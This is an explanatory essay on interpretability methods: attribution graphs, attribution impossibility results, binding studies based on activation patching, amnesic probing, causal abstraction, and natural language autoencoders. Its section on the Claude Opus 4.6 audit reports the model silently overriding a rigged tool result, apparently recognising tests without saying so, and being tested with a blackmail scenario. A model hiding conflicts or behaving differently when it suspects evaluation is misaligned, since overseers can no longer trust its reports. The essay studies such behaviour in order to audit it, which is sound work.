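A contribution can be followed exactly from layer to layer only if every step is a sum. Transformers break this condition in their feed-forward networks, in the calculation of attention weights, and in normalisation, which divides each activation by a measure of its size. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by analysing a replacement model whose steps are sums for a given prompt.

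Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the feed-forward networks' outputs instead of reconstructing an activation. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

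The replacement model alone is not accurate enough. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the original feed-forward output and its reconstruction, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model computed. The adjusted model reproduces every activation exactly on that prompt.

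An attribution graph shows how the tokens, latents and error nodes of this model influence each other and the output. If a source s has the value aₛ, its contribution to a latent t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The contributions to a latent add up exactly to its score before the sparsity rule, so the graph has a completeness property at every latent. A full graph can have millions of links, even for a short prompt. By default, the researchers remove about 90% of the nodes, which loses around 20% of the explained behaviour.

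A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), examines how Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt, but latents for Texas are active, and the graph traces them back to "Dallas". Latents for saying a capital lead back to the word "capital", and the two groups together promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

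Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the latents for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas latents have the role shown in the graph, at least for this prompt.

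Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) has since made the method available for open models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has extended it to models that process images, although human experts still had to derive the final explanation from each graph.

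### Where the trail ends

Error nodes have no incoming links, so influence from them cannot be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use the absolute strength of every link to calculate how much of the total influence on the output starts from the prompt's tokens. In a graph they present as representative, from a transcoder with 10 million latents, the share was 61%. With separate transcoders for each layer, it was 37%.

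Attribution can be much harder on unusual prompts. When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. Latents related to refusal were active later in the prompt, but the researchers could not trace them to their source.

Freezing attention leaves out a different part of the explanation, which is how the inputs determined where the model attended. An attention head multiplies a weight x by a value y, and both can depend on the input. If x is 2 and y is 3, freezing x turns xy into 2y, which assigns all 6 units of credit to y and none to x. The total is still correct, but the graph cannot credit inputs for their effect on the weight.

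Ameisen and colleagues show the consequences with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label B without showing how the model selected 1945. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later extended the graphs to show which latents interact to produce the attention weights.

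A graph can also reproduce every activation on its prompt and still mispredict the effect of a change, because the replacement model may compute the same values differently. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier latent. The graphs are therefore useful for identifying sources that may matter, but each source needs to be tested in the original model.

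### Impossibility theorems and direct tests

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, users cannot generally conclude from an input's positive credit that increasing it would increase the output, or from zero credit that the output is insensitive to it. Users often draw both conclusions. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

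The credit that a complete attribution method gives an input may not show how the output responds to small changes in that input. Suppose two models each have one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 2. The first computes 1.5x. The second computes 4x up to x = 1 and 5 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the current input, so every complete method gives x a credit of 3 in both. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Changing either model's output at 0 would also change the credit, even if the model stayed the same near 2.

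The theorem generalises this example under three conditions. The input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the last condition when the behaviour of interest is piecewise linear.

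Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model shows near the input. Sensitivity and specificity are the success rates for the two behaviours, each measured on the worst case in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and flipping a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to check whether the worst case occurs in trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They then used the attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing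 on images.

The plain gradient's partial success fits the theory. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small neighbourhood, the gradient perfectly separates models that are sensitive to an input from those that are nearly insensitive. Completeness helps attributions add up correctly but does not help them predict the effect of a small change. The theorem does not contradict the claim that integrated gradients account for the whole difference between an activation and its baseline value.

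*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of strongly correlated inputs. If two inputs are always equal, a model that uses only the first can make the same predictions as a model that uses only the second, but no single ranking can be faithful to both models. This is a problem for ranking inputs across retrained models, but less so for explaining one particular network.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether an output depends on an input, one can try random values of that input within a chosen range and check whether the output changes. This test never finds a dependence that isn't there, and each run makes it more likely to find a real one. If the output can change at most as fast as the input, and the aim is to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05, their formula gives a detection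 rate of 1 − 0.6ⁿ after n runs, or 92% after five.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs under the same conditions, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Knowledge of the model's structure could make a search more efficient, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the existing efficient methods lack guarantees of this kind.

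The same approach works for activations. To find out whether the word "not" influenced an activation, one can replace the word and recompute the activation. The result depends on whether one deletes the word, blanks it out or writes "now" instead. Some of these changes may also produce text unlike anything in the training data. The activation may then change because the input is unusual, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues warn about for altered images.

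## Interventions that test which concept belongs to which input

An attribution graph may trace an activation back to the words "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" without showing which shape was red. Researchers study how a network represents these pairings, and whether it uses them, by changing activations during a run and observing how its answers change.

### Keeping pairs apart

Suppose a network represents each concept by a vector and adds up the vectors for the concepts in a scene. For a red square and a blue circle, it stores red + square + blue + circle. A blue square and a red circle give the same sum, so no decoder can tell from it which color belongs to which shape.

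Multiplying each object's colour and shape vectors before adding avoids this. The outer product of a colour c and a shape s is a matrix with the entry cᵢsⱼ in row i and column j. If red and square are both (1, 0), and blue and circle are both (0, 1), then the outer product for a red square has a 1 in the top left corner and the one for a blue circle has a 1 in the bottom right. Their sum is the identity matrix. A scene with a blue square and a red circle has its ones on the other diagonal. Multiplying the red vector by the matrix gives the shape of the red object, which is (1, 0), a square, in the first scene and (0, 1), a circle, in the second.

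Smolensky proposed this code, the tensor product, in 1990. Its drawback is size, since two vectors with 4,096 entries each produce a matrix of almost 17 million numbers. Plate's holographic reduced representations (1995) keep the original length by adding up the matrix along diagonals that wrap around its edges. A two-by-two matrix has two such diagonals:

| Scene | Plain sum | Rows of the matrix | Sums of the diagonals |
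|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (2, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Blue square, red circle | (2, 2) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Two red squares | (4, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The shortened code still separates the first two scenes but confuses the first with a scene of two red squares. Such exact coincidences are unlikely with long random vectors, but reading out a shape returns the right vector plus noise, and the noise grows with the number of pairs. Plate therefore compared the result with a list of known vectors and picked the closest.

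Language models keep a separate activation for every token, so they don't have to compress all the pairs into one vector. They still need some way to mark which tokens belong together.

### Patching an activation

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for these marks in short texts, for example one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

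1. Run the model on this text and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second text with other people and countries, for example with Italy in place of France.
3. Return to the first text and replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy", leaving the other stored activations unchanged.
4. Ask where Alice and Bob live, and compare the probabilities of the answers with those from the unpatched run.

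If the answer for Alice changes from Paris to Rome and the answer for Bob stays Bangkok, the patched activations determine Alice's country and still carry whatever links it to her. If neither answer changes, the model doesn't use the difference between the two sets of activations, at least at this position. In LLaMA-30b, a 2023 model from Meta, the patched country replaced the old one for the right person, as expected.

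### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that the model adds one vector to the activations of the first name and the first country, and another to those of the second name and the second country. They call these vectors binding IDs. For the k-th country,

activation = vector for the country + binding ID k

and the same holds for names, with their own set of ID vectors. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

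This works only because the four activations stay at separate positions. If the network added them together, the sum would contain every concept and every ID once, regardless of who lived where, so the pairs would be lost again.

To test the explanation, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second and first countries' activations over 500 samples. The countries themselves average out, which leaves the difference between the two IDs. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which exchanges the IDs but not the countries. They did the same with the names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b then preferred the city that was correct in the original text:

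| Exchanged IDs | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same size, all three variants | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two cities in the text, so it would be about 0.5 if the change just disrupted the model. A score near zero means the model's answer was almost always the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of IDs restores the original pairs, and accuracy recovers, which is strong evidence that the vectors carry the pairing and that exchanging them doesn't just disrupt the model.

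When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed, so the IDs are not simply locations in the text. The IDs also transfer between tasks. In texts with three people, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, replacing the IDs with ones from a task about favourite foods gave 0.80, and IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71. The task's own IDs gave 0.88 and random vectors 0.31. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a stricter design. It estimates the ID vectors on half of the entities and tests them on the other half, so the vectors can't depend on particular names.

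Models do not use binding IDs in every task. In a multiple-choice task that lists "A: Positive" and "C: Negative" before the question, Feng and Steinhardt found that another model, tulu-13b, stored the letter directly in the activations at the end of the option's text. When they replaced the activations of the last word piece, "ative", and the space after it with those from a text with the letters swapped, almost all the answers changed, even though these tokens were identical in both texts. If the model had used binding IDs, this replacement should not have changed the answers.

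If the model uses binding IDs, the part of the activation at "France" that affects the answer identifies the country and its ID but not Alice, so a decoder also needs the activation at "Alice" to recover the pair. With direct binding, the decoder needs the activation at only one position.

### Pointers instead of answers

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed the pairing of concepts with inputs through a whole computation. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. Most of the results come from tests of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, each using 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

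In one test, the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its right answer, "tea", is the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the original one. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the activation contains |
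|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A reference to the first drink mentioned |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" isn't the right answer in either story, so the patch must have carried a reference to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original story. The change to "tea" occurred in all 80 cases, and the change to "beer" was also consistent. The model replaces the reference with the drink between layers 52 and 56, so a decoder that searches the last token's activation at layer 40 for the word "coffee" might find nothing, even though the model is about to answer "coffee".

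Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference, such as "first character", next to the information it will need and another where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves the information. They used similar swaps to locate the other steps. References to the characters and containers are at those words' positions in layers 20 to 34. In layers 33 to 38, they are also at the drinks' positions, and exchanging the two drinks' activations in those layers reverses the answer.

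For the same reason, a patch at one position can have no effect even when the model uses the information stored there. Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see the other. Patching this sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch changed the answer alone, but the two together did. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because a single patch replaces only one of the two copies.

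With only two characters and two containers, these tests can't show how well the references work in longer texts.

### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of texts in which different ways of retrieving an answer lead to different words:

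- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copied the last token's activation from the second text into the original, just before the layers that retrieve the answer:

| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer in the original |
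|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The word "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model represented position only roughly. This drop in the middle grew steadily as the lists lengthened from 3 to 20 groups. A group's position was also harder to read from the activations with linear probes in the middle of longer lists. This fits an earlier result by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that LLaMA-13b's accuracy fell to chance when they moved two binding IDs close together.

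The other two mechanisms partly compensate. Which one dominates depends on word order, because the activation at a word can't include information from later words. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim, so the model can retrieve "tea" by matching on "Tim". The activation at "Tim" can't include information from "tea", so answering "Who loves tea?" requires a pointer from "tea" back to "Tim".

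A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would produce the same result in this test, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", was missing from the original. Patching at the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier activation must have held a pointer that had no target in the original text.

A formula combining the three mechanisms, fitted to Gemma-2-2b's answers after thousands of patches, predicted probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.76 when it spread the probability over neighbouring positions, but 0.44 when it always picked the exact position. Giving every group the same probability scored 0.50. Because the 0.44 score understates the positional mechanism, the evidence for the other two mechanisms is the rise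 from 0.76 to 0.95.

Binding also got worse when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often fail to use facts in the middle of long texts.

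Training may change how much a model relies on position versus content. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies the same kind of patch to models that answer questions about up to eight objects. A model trained only on text relied on position, whereas models also trained on images matched objects by content, even when the question came as text.

Researchers know less about pairs that change during a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies texts where operations change the contents of boxes. In one test with CodeLlama-13B, changing the information about whether an object is in a box always produced the intended object, but the answer often left out the objects already there. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) traces how models update the pairs after two boxes swap contents, but covers only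 one swap.

### Removing information that a probe can read

Researchers can also delete information instead of replacing it, then check whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations to predict a property, such as whether a word begins a phrase, and removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

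For example, if a probe reads the property from the first entry of the activation (5, 2), the removal turns the activation into (0, 2). Deleting directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
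|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which scores about 59%, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, so BERT's word prediction depends on the part-of-speech directions.

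Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but their control gives little support for this. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything. BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57.0% to 4.7% whether they removed the directions for grammatical relations or the same number of random ones.

The task in the table was unusually easy because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end still had only a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Removing phrase-boundary information from the middle layers hurt BERT's predictions more than removing it from most other layers. Elazar and colleagues therefore suspect that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and that the last layer retains only a trace of it.

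The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the lost accuracy when BERT could see the word, so the network must have had the information in another form. A small effect on behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores a property, because it may use a form that the removal missed.

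### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose an activation stores the same number twice, as (x, y) with x = y for every real input, and the network outputs

x + 100 · ReLU(x − y)

For real inputs, the second term is zero and the output is x. If a researcher changes the first entry from 3 to 8 and leaves the second at 3, the output becomes 508. That output correctly shows how the weights respond to (8, 3), but no real input produces those two values.

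Feng and Steinhardt's position test can put a model in a state that no text could produce. In models with rotary encodings, researchers can assign any apparent position to an activation, and in one variant they gave several activations the same position. Patching whole activations is safer because each vector comes from a real run, but the combination of vectors from two runs may still never occur in a normal run. Answers such as "beer" are reassuring, since a model disrupted by the patch would be unlikely to produce the predicted word so consistently.

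### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers often want to patch one variable, such as the order of two names, without changing the rest of the activation. They can train an invertible map φ that transforms the activation h so that a few entries hold the variable. They then replace these entries with the corresponding entries from a second run and apply φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. If the network gives the same answers as a proposed algorithm does after the same replacement, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The share of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This general approach of matching a network to a simpler algorithm is called causal abstraction.

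Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. A perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
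- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition explains why the proof works. If an activation determines the input, φ can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the replacement, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that produces the required output, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

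The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the answer. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on new texts, even in Pythia language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. In one Pythia model, a linear map was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own.

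All the maps they tried failed for one algorithm in a smaller network, where accuracy stayed near 50%. They attribute this to the limited size of the non-linear map. Still, a high score from a flexible map is not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm.

This objection applies much less to the binding experiments. Feng and Steinhardt added fixed average vectors, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole activations, so neither used a trained map that could have done the pairing in place of the model. Prakash and colleagues trained a selection of directions for some of their patches, but patching whole activations gave the same pattern.

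Restricting φ to linear maps also avoids the theorem, but a linear map misses variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off in the dispute over small and large probes, and they offer no principled way to choose. A network with random weights is a useful baseline for such a map, as it is for probes.

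## Trained decoders that describe an activation in words

A probe or intervention tests a property that a researcher has already thought of. A decoder that writes text can point to a property nobody thought to test, but it can also describe information that the activation doesn't contain.

### Inputs with nearly the same activation

In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) use a decoder that writes only possible inputs, because they can check those. They collect inputs that produce nearly the same activation and look for what these inputs have in common. For example, if the inputs are pairs of digits that share only their sum, the activation reveals only that sum.

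Exact matches are rare in real networks, so Huang and colleagues accept every input x for which

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

Here z is the activation under study, f(x) is the activation that x produces, D is a distance measure, and ε is a tolerance the researchers choose.

There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so researchers train a small language model on activations and the inputs that produced them. Given an activation z, this decoder writes candidate inputs. The researchers then run each candidate through the original network and measure how far its activation is from z, which exposes wrong guesses. But if the decoder never writes a whole group of inputs that match z, the activation will look more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for such gaps in one task by enumerating the inputs.

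In another task, they trained a two-layer transformer to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. The network was right on 99.53% of new strings. The table shows what they found for a string in which the letter to count, g, occurs three times:

| Where they took the activation | Inputs with a similar activation | What it identifies |
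|---|---|---|
| At the g after the bar, before the first feed-forward network | g, three or four times | The letter and a rough count |
| At the same g, after that network | g, three times | The letter and the exact count |
| At the colon, one layer later | Various letters, three times | The count |

The answer depends only on the count, so the network can drop the letter. Huang and colleagues confirmed the route by activation patching. Replacing the attention output at the g in the first layer, or at the colon in the second, accounted for the whole change in the answer.

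The letter had not disappeared completely at the colon, though, and the result depends on the tolerance. With the two-digit code a + 10b and an activation of 43, a tolerance of 10%, as in the letter task, accepts every value from 39 to 47. Of the nine matching inputs, eight have b = 4, but each has a different a. The method would recover b but not a, although 43 determines both exactly. Huang and colleagues accept this because later layers can read large differences more easily than small ones. But they also adjusted the tolerance ε until the matching inputs shared a coherent concept, so the result is partly their choice.

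### Answering questions about an activation

Collecting similar inputs works best when the inputs have a simple, known format. For ordinary text, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models called activation oracles. An oracle receives an activation in place of a token's vector, followed by a question such as "What language is this text in?"

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles on data from Pan and colleagues, in which an earlier instruction in the conversation determines the answer. In one example, a user tells an assistant to bring up a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes.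 Karvonen and colleagues had found that oracles answer better if they first learn to reconstruct the text around an activation.

The oracles of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were unreliable. Rewording a question slightly could shift their scores by 10%. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Some oracles trained heavily to reproduce text ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attributed part of this unreliability to having trained the oracles on a single narrow dataset.

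A question can also suggest a plausible answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can output "yes" without using any information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to a description that mentions Russian when no question has suggested it.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to produce such descriptions without labelled answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. Each round of training has these steps:

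1. Take an activation h from a middle-to-late layer of the model and scale it to length one.
2. Feed it to the verbaliser, a copy of the model that writes a description z of at most about 500 tokens.
3. Feed only the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced h. A learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
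5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and adjust the verbaliser to make descriptions with a low error more likely.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass from the reconstructor back through the verbaliser's sampled words. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions get a higher reward.

The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is readable, and in early experiments some verbalisers wrote garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text cut off at a random point and lists the features that matter most for predicting the next token. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. During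 later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this initial style.

After the warm start, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

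Explained variance is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide one in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of a description. It reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA on the same model that saw the activations at those 12 positions. A verbaliser could therefore get much of its score by quoting the nearest words. The 12-position NLA copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, which sees a single position.

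### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

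They then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, but rarely mentioned other foreign languages. A general tendency of the verbaliser to mention foreign languages therefore can't explain the result.

Because the references started so early, the researchers suspected faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search did not depend on the NLA, so its result is good evidence for the explanation as a whole, although it doesn't confirm any single sentence in the descriptions.

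In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that result. An attribution graph supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

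The researchers also looked for signs that Opus recognised tests without saying so. They flagged a response if the description at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. With 50 descriptions per response, a false reference in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of responses. In a control set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, they flagged only two, both about designing evaluations.

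The share of flagged responses also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation encoding only the artificial style of a prompt would pass the same checks. They are right that the checks therefore don't settle whether the model believes it is being tested. The method also misses cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it.

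### True themes and invented details

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false statements about the source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the text. Claims about the theme were true most often, followed by claims about names, then quotations and other details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject correctly but named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text.

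Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence is useful in practice, but the descriptions don't confirm each other independently. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can repeat the same error.

The reconstructor can also help check a description's claims. Deleting a true claim usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns are noisy averages, so the error can't show whether a particular claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

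All these measurements concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors most want to rely on the NLA's claims about what the model is planning or suspects, and the measurements don't show how often those are wrong.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to locate the activation. They imagine a state described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as reflecting the model's decision to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to locate the activation, the second could be false or missing without affecting the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a similar view and judges the truth of each claim separately.

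This is an argument about what the training rewards, and it doesn't show how often descriptions go wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested it on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A description c of an activation h gets the score

cos(AR(c), h)

where AR(c) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from c. Denamganaï compared the NLA's own description with several kinds of alternative and counted how often the original scored higher:

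| Alternative | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| Description of an activation from another conversation | 100% (320 of 320 comparisons) |
| Original with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" | 60.2% |
| Original with one word replaced mechanically, six methods | 48.0–50.9% |

The result for a changed claim comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval (47.1% to 72.8%) includes the 50% that guessing would give.

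The score nevertheless picked out the right activation among 40 in 95.0% of cases, and in 94.9% after one claim in the description had become false. Choosing among 40 takes only log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits of information, which the theme of a conversation can easily supply.

The geometry explains why a false detail costs so little. The reconstructor's output already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the output by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. The error therefore grows to roughly

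√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

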